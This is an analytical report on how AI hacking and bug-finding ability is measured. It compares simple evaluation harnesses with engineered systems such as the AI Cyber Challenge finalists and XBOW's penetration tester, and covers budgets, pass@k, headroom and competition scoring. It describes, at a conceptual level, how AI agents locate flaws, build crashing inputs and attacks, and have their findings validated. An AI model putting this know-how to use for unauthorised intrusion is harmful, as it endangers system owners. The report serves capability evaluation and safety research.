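# What heavily engineered AI bug-finding and hacking systems show about capability that model evaluations miss

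## How a model's hacking ability is measured, and what could be missed

Large language models can find security flaws in software and, in some cases, break into computer systems with little human help. AI developers and government institutes test how well each new model does this, and the results inform decisions about how to release the model and with what safeguards. In most of these tests, the model runs inside a fairly simple program and is scored on how many hacking exercises it solves.

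Other teams put the same models inside much larger systems. Some built theirs for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held for programs that find and patch software flaws on their own. Others sell automated penetration tests, in which a company attacks a customer's website or network with the customer's permission and reports the weak points. If a model can do far more inside these systems than in the official tests, the tests understate what it makes possible, and safety decisions based on them rely on too low an estimate. But the larger systems also contain other security tools, may cost more to run and are often tested on different tasks, so a high score from one of them is hard to interpret.

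### The model and the program around it

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server. The scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it in a loop. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next.

Scaffolds vary widely in size. A plain agent, such as OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, is a model running in a general-purpose coding or shell loop with no security-specific components. An engineered system combines one or more models with security tools, several agents, checks on their results and a scheduler. An engineered system that finds, proves and often patches software vulnerabilities without human help is a cyber reasoning system (CRS), the kind that competed for DARPA's prize.

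Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance on a task, can change scores a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a test of general assistant work, cites a forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software-engineering benchmark under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. These figures are for one model from 2024 on coding tasks, so they don't provide an estimate for hacking, but they show why testers worry about weak elicitation.

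### One run, from prompt to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides 40 hacking exercises and a simple agent for attempting them. One exercise is a website that asks for a password and a one-time code. The site's source files reveal the login details, and a bug in how the site compares values lets a visitor get past the one-time code.

In this capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the prompt gives the model the server's address and a list of files, and asks it to capture the flag, a secret string on the server. The model gets a copy of the source code with a dummy flag. It can study the code freely, but it has to attack the running server to get the real flag.

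The model then works in a loop. In each round, it reads its memory and writes a response that includes one shell command. The scaffold executes the command on a Linux machine with security tools and adds the output to the memory, which in this agent holds the original prompt and the last three rounds. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds. It scores 1 if the model submits the right string and 0 otherwise, even if the model found both flaws and failed only at the last step.

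Recent assessments keep most of this design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, a company that releases the weights of its models, describes a test in which the model issues shell commands in a sealed-off machine until it produces the exact flag or runs out of commands. The scaffold, test environment, budget and scoring rule together make up the evaluation harness, and Reflection calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". Reflection had not tuned its harness for security work and expected a stronger one to raise the score.

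Testers vary the token budget more than any other part of the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, for each task in the suite it uses to calculate trends. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps them so that results stay comparable between models, and because success rates without the cap are too high for its trend calculation to work. Three other groups made different choices. Seah, Zheng and colleagues ran tests for a network of government institutes in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, wrote *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026),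 Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary ran plain agents on a public set of deliberately vulnerable websites from XBOW, a penetration-testing company.

| Source | Tasks | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Suite of short cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| Seah and colleagues | 40 Cybench and 79 InterCode CTFs | 2.5 million tokens, with a 5 million variant |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 71 CTFs | 50 million tokens |
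| Reflection | 50 CTFs | 1,000 commands |
| Dhakal and colleagues | 104 web CTFs | $0.75 when the model is GPT-5 |

The CTF budgets in two publications from the same institute thus differ by a factor of twenty. Nobody can convert 1,000 commands into tokens or dollars without the logs, so a reader who sees only two percentages has little idea whether the budgets were comparable.

### From a crash to a break-in

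A lot of bug-finding involves no flag. For example, a software library that opens image files can be tested by fuzzing, which means running it on a huge number of generated inputs, such as two million slightly damaged images, to find one that makes it fail. A library runs only when another program calls it, so someone has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes each image from the fuzzer to the code under test.

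Suppose an image with a false width makes the library crash. That file is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw. It only closes the victim's image viewer, so it is not yet a working attack. An exploit uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as making the viewer run the attacker's program. Turning a PoV into an exploit can take a lot of work, and some crashes never lead to one. A system that produces hundreds of crashing files may therefore still not be able to break into anything.

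The flaw's origin also matters. Test organisers often plant synthetic vulnerabilities, for example by deleting a length check from the image library, so they know the answer in advance. A zero-day is a real flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about when someone found it.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal, rather than deal with a single flaw. Experts build AISI's ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form a sequence, and the agent starts with access to the network. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. AISI's ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so finishing one is evidence that an agent could attack a poorly defended network, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

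### One attempt or many

A model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, even when nothing has changed. The share of tasks solved in one attempt is pass@1, and the share solved at least once in k attempts is pass@k. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in the Codex scaffold twice on their 104 tasks, and it solved 70 each time. It solved 59 tasks in both runs and 81 in at least one, so pass@1 was 67.3% and pass@2 was 77.9%. Seah and colleagues gave two openly available models ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks. One model had both successes and failures on 45 of the tasks, and the other had both on 39.

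If a model has the same chance p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten attempts. Pass@10 is often the more relevant figure for a patient attacker, because one working exploit is enough. But ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, so comparing one system's pass@10 with another's pass@1 doesn't compare them on equal budgets.

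### Headroom

Let P(s, m, b) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that model m solves inside scaffold s on budget b. The headroom of model m at budget b is then

H(m, b) = P(best system, m, b) − P(evaluation harness, m, b).

Both measurements have to use the same model, and the result may not hold for other models. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a fuller terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold, but GPT-4o did worse.

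Nobody has built the best system, so comparing against a real engineered system gives at most a lower bound on H. H also cannot exceed 1 − P(evaluation harness, m, b). In 2024 the agents in Cybench, working without hints, solved only exercises that the fastest human teams had finished within 11 minutes. By May 2026 AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, under the 2.5-million-token cap. A better scaffold cannot raise a score of 100%, so any headroom for such a model can only show up on harder tasks.

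The budget has to match too. Suppose the engineered system spends a larger sum b′ while the evaluation spent b. The difference between the two scores then splits into two parts:

P(best system, m, b′) − P(evaluation harness, m, b) = H(m, b′) + [P(evaluation harness, m, b′) − P(evaluation harness, m, b)].

The part in square brackets is what the simple harness would have gained from the extra money. The evaluation misses this gain, but anyone can capture it by raising the limit, without any engineering. The gain may be large for recent models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the testing company Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Seah and colleagues found almost no such gain. Doubling the limit barely changed the success rate of one of their models,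 even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, because it had mostly been repeating itself. The effect of a larger budget should therefore be measured for each model, and it should not be called headroom.

### Five reasons for a higher score

An engineered system may outscore a published evaluation for any of five reasons:

1. Better use of the model. The system splits up the work, keeps notes and checks claims, and so the same model solves tasks that it would otherwise fail.
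2. A larger budget. The system has more tokens, more attempts or more hours. Giving the plain agent the same budget removes this difference.
3. Tools that work without the model. A fuzzer finds crashes whether or not a language model is running next to it. Switching the model off shows how many.
4. A newer or different model. The system may use a model that came out after the evaluation, or several models at once.
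5. Easier or different tasks. The system may have source code where the evaluated agent had only a web address, or its makers may have chosen the targets. Dhakal and colleagues mention one system whose headline score came from 50 selected tasks out of the benchmark's 104.

Strictly speaking, headroom is only the improvement that comes from using the model better. The formula already excludes the effects of changing the budget, model or tasks, but the result will include bugs the system's fuzzer would have found alone unless those are subtracted first.

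Dhakal and colleagues complain that in research on automated penetration testing, the model, prompt, tools, budget and choice of tasks all vary together from one paper to the next. To address this, they run a plain agent as a control, using the same model as the engineered system or the closest one available. They subtract the plain agent's score from the engineered system's score and call the difference the architecture residual. This controls for the choice of model, but the residual can still include the effects of different tools, and of different budgets if nobody has matched them.

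The other tools can matter a lot. Suppose that an engineered system solves 80 of 100 tasks, a plain agent with the same model and budget solves 60, and the system's fuzzer alone solves 50. The architecture residual is 20 points, but how many of those points are headroom depends on how many tasks the agent and the fuzzer both solve.

| Solved by both agent and fuzzer | Solved by at least one of them | Left for better use of the model |
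|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 10 |
| 30 | 80 | 0 |

If the agent and the fuzzer have 30 solved tasks in common, running them side by side and pooling their results would match the engineered system's score of 80, so the system's planning and coordination would have added nothing. If they have 50 in common, the fuzzer finds nothing that the agent misses, and all 20 extra tasks come from better use of the model. Subtracting the fuzzer's 50 from the system's 80 gives 30, which is only what the model adds on top of this fuzzer. The model solves 60 tasks without the fuzzer, and an ordinary evaluation would already have counted them.

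### Two opposed readings

Some people take the success of engineered systems to mean that published scores are far below what is possible. Testers' own reports offer some support for this. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods and describe their results as a lower bound, and several developers say the same of their own scores. This gives the direction of the error but not its size. If the error is large, a model should score much higher in an engineered system than as a plain agent with the same tasks and budget, and much of the gain should remain after subtracting what the system's fuzzer finds alone. Putting a new model into an existing engineered system should also reveal abilities that the model's published assessment missed.

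The opposing view is that engineered results mostly reflect budgets, different tools, newer models and easier tasks. Seah and colleagues offer a little support for this, since neither rewording the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect on the success rate of the two models they tested. But those changes are small compared with building a dedicated system, and the models were not strong. If this view is right, the gap between engineered systems and plain agents should shrink to a few points when everything else is equal. Plain agents with newer models should overtake older engineered systems, and a CRS with its model switched off should still find many of the same flaws.

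Each reading could be right for a different kind of work. Fuzzers are good at producing crashes but of little use for moving through a corporate network, so the model's share of the success may be quite different in the two cases.

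## What was built: competition systems, commercial penetration testers and evaluation scaffolds

How much a system's results reveal about its model depends on what the model does in that system. In some systems, the model picks the code to examine and builds the input that makes it fail, while in others it does little more than write starting inputs for a fuzzer.

The seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge are the easiest systems to compare, because the rules required them to publish their code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied all seven codebases in *SoK*. (The first author of *Cybench* is a different Zhang.) At least two security experts reviewed each codebase, and where a team's description disagreed with its code, they relied on the code. Several authors belonged to competing teams, so they know the systems well but aren't neutral.

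In the final in summer 2025, each system ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers supplied the source code of real open-source programs written in C and Java, many of which contained synthetic vulnerabilities, along with build scripts and fuzz targets. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. Teams earned most of their points from PoVs, patches and correct pairings of the two, and never had to turn a crash into an exploit.

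### One flaw's route through a cyber reasoning system

If a recent change to the image library from the earlier example had removed the check on an image's width, no two finalists would have handled the flaw in the same way. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell contain more or less every step described here, and the other four systems leave some out.

Five of the seven systems begin the search by listing suspicious places in the code, or bug candidates. To find them, they combine models that read the code with static analysis tools, which look for risky patterns without running the program. Some add a list of functions that programmers often misuse. A model that reads the change to the image library has a good chance of noticing the missing check. But these methods raise a lot of false alarms, so the systems have to filter the list before spending much money on any one candidate.

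RoboDuck filters candidates partly by the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so RoboDuck can measure how strongly the model favours an answer without having it write a long argument. Artiphishell and another finalist, Lacrosse, instead take a weighted vote among several tools and models. If the filter wrongly drops the width candidate, the agents will probably not return to it, although a fuzzer may still hit the flaw by chance.

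A surviving candidate is only a location in the code. The system now needs an image file that makes the library run that code, and the library may reject any file without a valid header before it reads the width. Five systems have an agent for building such files. The agent can read the source code and, in some systems, the chain of function calls that leads to the suspicious line, a record of which lines ran, or the program's state in a debugger. In nearly every system, the model writes a Python script that produces the file instead of writing the file's bytes directly. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell divide this job between two agents. One gets the program to reach the suspicious line, and the other looks for values that make it fail there.

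If the second agent sets the width to a huge number, the system checks whether this triggered the flaw by running the file through a version of the library compiled with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at the first invalid memory access. Team Atlanta, which built the winning system, Atlantis, calls such an automatic check an oracle and argues that running many methods side by side only works if an oracle sorts out the results. With a sanitizer in place, a model can guess wrong about the width any number of times without producing a false report.

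A file that reaches the right code without causing a crash may still be useful. Five systems pass such files to their fuzzers, which then try many small variations. Starting from the agent's file gets a fuzzer past the image header, which it might never do from random bytes. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also show their agents how far the fuzzers have got.

This exchange makes it hard to tell which component found a bug. A model may write the script that generates a fuzzer's starting file, and the fuzzer may then produce the image that causes the crash. The log would list the crash under the fuzzer, though the fuzzer might have found nothing on its own. Counting the crashes each component reported therefore doesn't measure the model's contribution.

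One missing check can let hundreds of images crash the program, so the system next removes duplicate crashes. Most systems compare the functions active at the moment of the crash, or the sanitizer's error message. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain also ask a model whether two crashes have the same cause. Grouping too coarsely can hide real flaws. In one competition program, the organisers planted five flaws on different lines of the same function, and a system that groups crashes by function treats all five as one.

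To patch the bug, an agent takes the crash report, searches the code for where the width check belongs and writes a fix. In four systems, a separate agent first works out the root cause. Each system then rebuilds the library with the fix and runs it on the crashing image again, and all but one also run the project's own tests. If anything fails, the agent gets the error and tries again. Artiphishell also fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to check whether a slightly different image still crashes it.

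The oracle for patches is much weaker than the one for crashes. Team Atlanta gives the example of a Java patch that catches every error at the program's entry point, which stops the PoV from causing a crash but leaves the flaw in place. Testing patches can also be slow. A patch for nginx, a widely used web server, took the team more than ten minutes to test, which limited how many patching agents it could use. Before submitting, four systems look for the smallest set of patches that stops every known PoV, because a second patch for the same flaw loses points.

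### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. The team included any technique that found something the others missed. Its system, Atlantis, has three bug finders that work largely independently, one for C, one for Java and one for both languages.

Two of these run on every C program, and the team deliberately made them different. Atlantis-C adds a lot of measuring code when it compiles the program, which helps it steer its fuzzers towards chosen places but can go wrong on a project with an unusual build. It makes little use of language models. Atlantis-Multilang relies on them much more, for example to write inputs and to work out which file format a fuzz target expects. It leaves the build alone, so it keeps running if Atlantis-C's altered build fails.

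Atlantis also has the largest collection of tools that work without a model. It was the only finalist with concolic execution, a technique that records the conditions an input met on its way through a program and then calculates a new input that would take a different path. Existing tools of this kind could not handle large programs, and the team put a lot of work into making its own versions usable.

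Atlantis has eight patching agents and stops as soon as one of them produces a patch that passes the checks. The team built six of them and took the other two, Aider and SWE-Agent, from open-source projects. *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), also describes an agent called ClaudeLike and explains how it differs from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant. So part of the winning system was close to a plain agent. The team also reports that on its tasks, the small model GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger models, including ones trained to reason at length. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the team only guesses at the reason.

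Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, built Buttercup to follow a fixed sequence of small tasks instead of letting a model plan the work. The system calls a model only where conventional tools do badly. The company also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected a mid-tier model to be good enough for narrow questions.

Buttercup finds bugs mostly through ordinary fuzzing across many machines, plus models that write Python programs to generate inputs. A separate agent tries to build PoVs directly. Buttercup makes no list of candidates, so this agent decides what looks suspicious as it works. Four agents share the patching: one finds the cause, one chooses a strategy, one writes the fix, and one studies failures and suggests corrections. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, an overview of the seven designs written before the results were out, the company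 never submitted a patch without a PoV.

RoboDuck gives models far more freedom. Theori, a company based in Austin, wrote its own library for running agents and let the agents do as much of the work as possible. Everything in the system is attached to a bug candidate. Infer, a static analysis tool, and several models propose candidates. Agents then sort through them, build proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) for the promising ones and write patches. When the organisers sent an alert from another tool, RoboDuck compared it with its list of candidates to judge whether it was real.

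RoboDuck also submitted patches for flaws it had never triggered. It waited at least 45 minutes first and took into account how well its ordinary patches had done. Trail of Bits reported, based on interviews with the team, that RoboDuck could submit up to two of these speculative patches for each one backed by a PoV. This let Theori score on flaws that a model could recognise in the code but couldn't turn into a crash. Wrong patches were also more likely, because a crash was the best check on the model's judgement.

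These designs provide different kinds of evidence about models. When RoboDuck finds a flaw, a model has usually helped choose the location and build the input. A success by Buttercup is better evidence of what a mid-tier model can do once experts have broken the problem into pieces. Most official tests don't provide this kind of help, so it could well produce headroom. Atlantis uses so many strong conventional tools that it is hard to infer anything about the model from the design alone. Zhang and colleagues did not run the systems with parts switched off, which they name as a limitation of their study.

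### A finalist that AI mostly wrote

Large teams built some of these systems. The technical report on Atlantis lists 46 authors, and Artiphishell, from a university team called Shellphish, has 53 components and a custom platform to coordinate them.

FuzzingBrain is the counterexample. Its team, based at Texas A&M University, was among the smallest in the final, and AI tools wrote more than 90% of the system's code. The structure is simple: 23 strategies, each a separate Python script that needs little else to run, so a useless script doesn't affect the others. Twelve search a whole program, eight examine recent changes, and three handle special cases. The scripts differ in how much code they show the model and what advice they give it about particular types of flaw.

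Trail of Bits estimated that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's PoVs came directly from models, with thousands of agents working at once and conventional fuzzing as a fallback. The estimate is rough because the company based it on an interview and had not seen the code. It fits what Zhang and colleagues found in the code, which used no fuzzing technique beyond running standard fuzzers in parallel.

FuzzingBrain came fourth out of seven finalists, so a small team with AI-written code could compete with much larger ones. The system used about $75,000 of computing and model calls, more than any other finalist except Atlantis. Spending on many attempts may have partly made up for having less engineering.

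BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, is at the other extreme. It finds bugs mainly by fuzzing and program analysis, and uses language models only for side jobs such as writing starting inputs. Even if it found every planted flaw, that would be little evidence of how good language models are at finding bugs. Calling all seven finalists "AI systems" hides how much they differ in their reliance on language models.

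### XBOW's penetration tester

XBOW's commercial penetration testing system attacks a running website, often without seeing its source code. Nobody gives it a fuzz target, and it can't rely on a sanitizer to confirm findings because most web flaws don't cause crashes.

de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, describe the design in outline. A central coordinator keeps track of what the system has learned about the target, ranks the leads and hands out tasks. The tasks go to agents that specialise in different types of flaw. During a real test, the system examines the same target several times from different angles, so a weakness that one agent misses may still turn up later.

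Human testers work with a web browser and Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and changing the traffic between a browser and a website. Both are hard for language models to operate, so XBOW's engineers wrote replacements for its agents, with input and output that suit a model. This sort of engineering can produce headroom directly, because a model that understands a flaw may still fail if it can't operate the browser.

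Before the system reports a finding, a validator checks that the attack worked. Validators serve the same purpose as sanitizers in a CRS, but XBOW's staff have to write and maintain them. After XBOW switched to GPT-5, a validator sometimes wrongly accepted the model's cross-site scripting attacks, which are meant to run an attacker's code in another visitor's browser. The company said it needed to update its system to keep up with the model.

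De Moor and Ziegler don't say how many agents XBOW runs at once, what its tools do in detail, how its validators work, how many tokens a test uses or how many people built the system. Outsiders can download and examine Atlantis or Buttercup, but for XBOW they have only the company's description, which dates from August 2025. The system may have changed a lot since then.

### What the official testers run

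Evaluation scaffolds from 2026 are far smaller, at least where the testers describe them. Reflection used Mirror, its own publicly available general-purpose scaffold. The model works on a fresh Linux or Windows machine with standard security tools, such as Python and pwntools, a toolkit for writing exploits. In some tasks the model can read the source code or the compiled program, and in others it can only probe a running target. The setup has no coordinator and no second agent to check the model's work. Reflection doesn't report how many attempts the model got per task.

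AISI uses a larger collection of tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, along with the institute's cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 had ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network. This gives the model some of the benefit of the repeated tries built into XBOW's product, but the published description doesn't mention any way for the model to carry what it learned from one attempt to the next.

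Irregular's tests of OpenAI's latest flagship have moved closer to the engineered systems' work in that they include challenges on real, current software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 of these challenges, along with 22 short exercises and ten long attack scenarios. The 226 challenges have no planted flaw or intended solution. The model gets a goal that the testers can verify, such as changing a message on a phone without permission, and has to work out how to achieve it. Some targets were easier to attack than in normal use. For example, the testers switched off a web browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack.

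Irregular doesn't describe the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts or the budget, though the model must have had several attempts, because Irregular reports which tasks it solved "at least once". Readers can't tell whether the model worked alone in a simple loop or had help from a more elaborate system, so they can't estimate how much better it could do on these tasks.

The developers treat hacking ability as depending on more than the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them.

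### The set-ups side by side

The table compares the engineered systems with the evaluations. The four competition systems had the same spending limits, and each did one scored run. Two years is the length of the competition, so it is only a rough guide to how long a team spent building.

| Set-up | Agents and models | Other tools and checks | Attempts and budget | Team and build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
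| Atlantis | Three bug finders and eight patching agents; several commercial models and one the team trained further | Several kinds of fuzzer, concolic execution, sanitizers, patch tests | Up to $50,000 for models and $85,000 for computing, across 53 projects | 46 named authors; two-year competition |
| Buttercup | Fixed workflow with mid-tier models; four patching agents | Parallel fuzzing, sanitizers, patch tests with several PoVs | Same limits | Company team, size not documented; two-year competition |
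| RoboDuck | Agents that propose, filter, trigger and patch bug candidates | Infer, fuzzing, debugger, sanitizers, patch tests | Same limits | Company team, size not documented; two-year competition |
| FuzzingBrain | 23 separate strategies; models from several companies | Standard fuzzers, sanitizers, patch tests | Same limits | Among the smallest teams; over 90% AI-written code; two-year competition |
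| XBOW | One coordinator and an undisclosed number of specialised agents | Web tools made for models; validators | Several passes over each target; budget undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Reflection, 50 CTFs | One model in a general scaffold | Shell with standard security tools; exact flag | 1,000 commands per attempt; number of attempts not stated | Not stated; not tuned for security |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | Number of agents not stated | Simulated network of 32 steps | Ten attempts for GPT-5.5; token budget not stated for this run | Not stated |
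| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Real products, long scenarios and short exercises; goals that testers can verify | More than one attempt on at least some tasks; budget not stated | Not stated |

The budget column omits one large difference, computing power. Kim and colleagues planned to give each whole-program challenge about 1,500 processor cores for twelve hours, and each code-change challenge about 3,000 cores for six. Both come to about 18,000 core-hours, or two years on a single core. Most of the tools that use this much computing are fuzzers. An agent on one test machine could start the same fuzzer but could not match the scale of the search.

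### What a plain agent lacks, and what it can write for itself

A plain agent has a shell, so it can write and run programs, and several parts of a CRS are programs. In the finalists' systems, models wrote scripts that build a valid image file, rules that describe a file format and code that makes small variations of an input. A capable plain agent with access to the target program's source code can write these too. It can also compile the target with a sanitizer, which gives it much the same oracle for memory flaws in C that Atlantis had.

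Newer models also need less help with planning each step. De Moor and Ziegler saw GPT-5 write, in a single turn, long sequences of shell commands that explored a target and then began the attack, depending on what came back. Earlier models had mostly issued short commands and waited for the results. A budget of 1,000 commands therefore allows much more work from a model that puts a whole program into each command than from one that uses each command for a small step such as listing a folder.

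Some models also check their own work. In one of Irregular's phone challenges, GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered the relevant system software, tested its attack on databases it had made, and confirmed that the attack worked before touching the real message. An engineered system might have assigned those steps to separate agents. But Irregular doesn't describe its scaffold, so this doesn't prove that a plain agent would have done the same.

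FuzzingBrain suggests that AI tools can even write the program that coordinates the agents, although people directed that work and decided what to build. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They also think conventional tools will stay useful, because models still make things up and can give different answers to the same question.

Other missing parts are resources that only the tester can provide. An agent can't give itself 3,000 cores. If its machine has no internet connection, as in Reflection's tests, it can't download a fuzzer that the testers didn't install. It can write a program that sends tasks to twenty other agents, but the program is useless unless the agent has permission to call a model. If its run ends after a fixed number of tokens, it can't resume the next day with notes on what failed. Testers could supply most of these resources without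 designing a new system.

An independent check on whether an attack worked is harder to replace. In a CTF the flag provides that check, and in C code a sanitizer provides it for memory errors. On an ordinary website with no planted flag, a plain agent has only its own judgment that an attack succeeded. It can write a test, but the misunderstanding that led to a false finding may also lead it to write a test that passes. XBOW's staff write validators separately from the agent, and have had to keep correcting the validators as the models changed.

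## What the AI Cyber Challenge final showed

The seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of 63 planted flaws in about 143 hours and patched 43. No single system came close to finding 54, and an ordinary fuzzer could have found many of these flaws without a model. The total therefore has to be broken down before anyone can use it as evidence about models.

### The challenges and the scoring rule

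The scored round began on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results in August. The organisers sent out 53 challenges, but five came without a fuzz target and earned no points. The other 48 came from 24 open-source programs, ranging from a library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. Sixteen challenges covered a whole program and 32 covered a recent change. Eight contained no planted flaw, so the systems could score on them only by finding zero-days.

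The organisers wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that models would not have seen the answers in training. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted only if some input to a supplied fuzz target made the program crash. Teams were not allowed to compare the code with its public version to spot the organisers' edits.

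Not all of the flaws were subtle. In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, calls the flaws planted in it fairly straightforward, though he hadn't looked much at the other projects. Zhang and colleagues mention three backdoors that were labeled "flag", as in a capture-the-flag contest, and that a patch could fix by deleting them.

A PoV earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on an alert from another tool up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. Correctly pairing a PoV with its patch added half of their combined value, and a wrong pairing lost points. A system could therefore get 12 points for immediately finding a flaw, patching it and pairing the PoV with the patch, but at most 2 for only finding it. The emphasis on patching suited DARPA's aim of helping the people who maintain software,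 but it makes the scores a poor guide to hacking ability, because an attacker has no use for the patch.

The organisers multiplied each challenge's total by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 20% lost about 41%. Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate, but duplicate PoVs didn't. The organisers also tested each patch against every PoV any team had submitted for the same flaw, so a patch that passed its own team's tests could still earn nothing.

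### Why the published totals differ

Competition manager Andrew Carney listed 70 planted flaws in the first announcement, his slides *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists 63.

| | First announcement | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
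| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 25 (Zhang and colleagues); 27 (Woeste) |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 12 (Zhang and colleagues) |

An editor's note on DARPA's page attributes the change to "further review" but gives no details. According to the scoring guide, the organisers settled the list of flaws after the round, using their own test inputs and patches together with the teams' results, which may explain the change. The number found stayed at 54, so the seven removed entries were probably ones that no system had found. They may have been duplicates, or flaws that no input could reach, but this is a guess.

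The teams' systems patched 43 flaws, about 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA's page incorrectly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that were patched.

The figures for individual teams have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis with 43 of 70 flaws and FuzzingBrain with 28 of 70. But FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* says its 28 include six zero-days, which were not among the 70 planted flaws. The counts are useful for comparing teams, but the percentages Kim and colleagues calculate from them don't measure the share of planted flaws each system found.

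The number of real flaws rose from 18 to 25 because the first count was provisional. Carney wrote in the slides that more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. Zhang and colleagues later used the full competition database and counted 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects. Every team found at least one. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped report the flaws. She writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues. No source explains the difference between 25 and 27, but it may come from how people grouped crashes with related causes.

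The 25 findings are real crashes, but some weren't security problems and would have been no use to an attacker. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so a file that causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability. Some projects had fixed their flaws before anyone reported them. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software, had already found one that was still unfixed.

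DARPA compares the 86% with the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 37% of the planted flaws. The two percentages don't show how much of the gain came from better models, because the systems and the conditions also improved in that year. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025), an account by a member of the team behind BugBuster, reports that the semifinal lasted one day and had budgets hundreds of times smaller than the final's. The semifinal also included the Linux kernel, which the organisers dropped from the final.

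### Why a low score doesn't mean a weak system

The table shows the final scores and the numbers of correct PoVs and patches. Both counts include zero-days. The patch numbers are calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| System | Final score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | Did nothing on the Apache POI challenges |
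| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | Stopped scoring after the third of seven phases |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | Stopped scoring after the fourth phase; many wrong patches |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | Many wrong patches |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | Several faults, including a wrong budget setting for models |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | Main scheduling machine ran out of memory |

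BugBuster found only two fewer flaws than Atlantis but finished sixth, with about a quarter of Atlantis's points. Its team blames a bug in the submission code for most of the missing patch points. The team added the components for choosing and submitting patches late, in response to the rule on duplicate patches. Lkmidas writes that the team finished them very close to the deadline, which he calls a nightmare for testing. The score is therefore a very poor measure of how well BugBuster could find flaws, or even of how well it could write patches.

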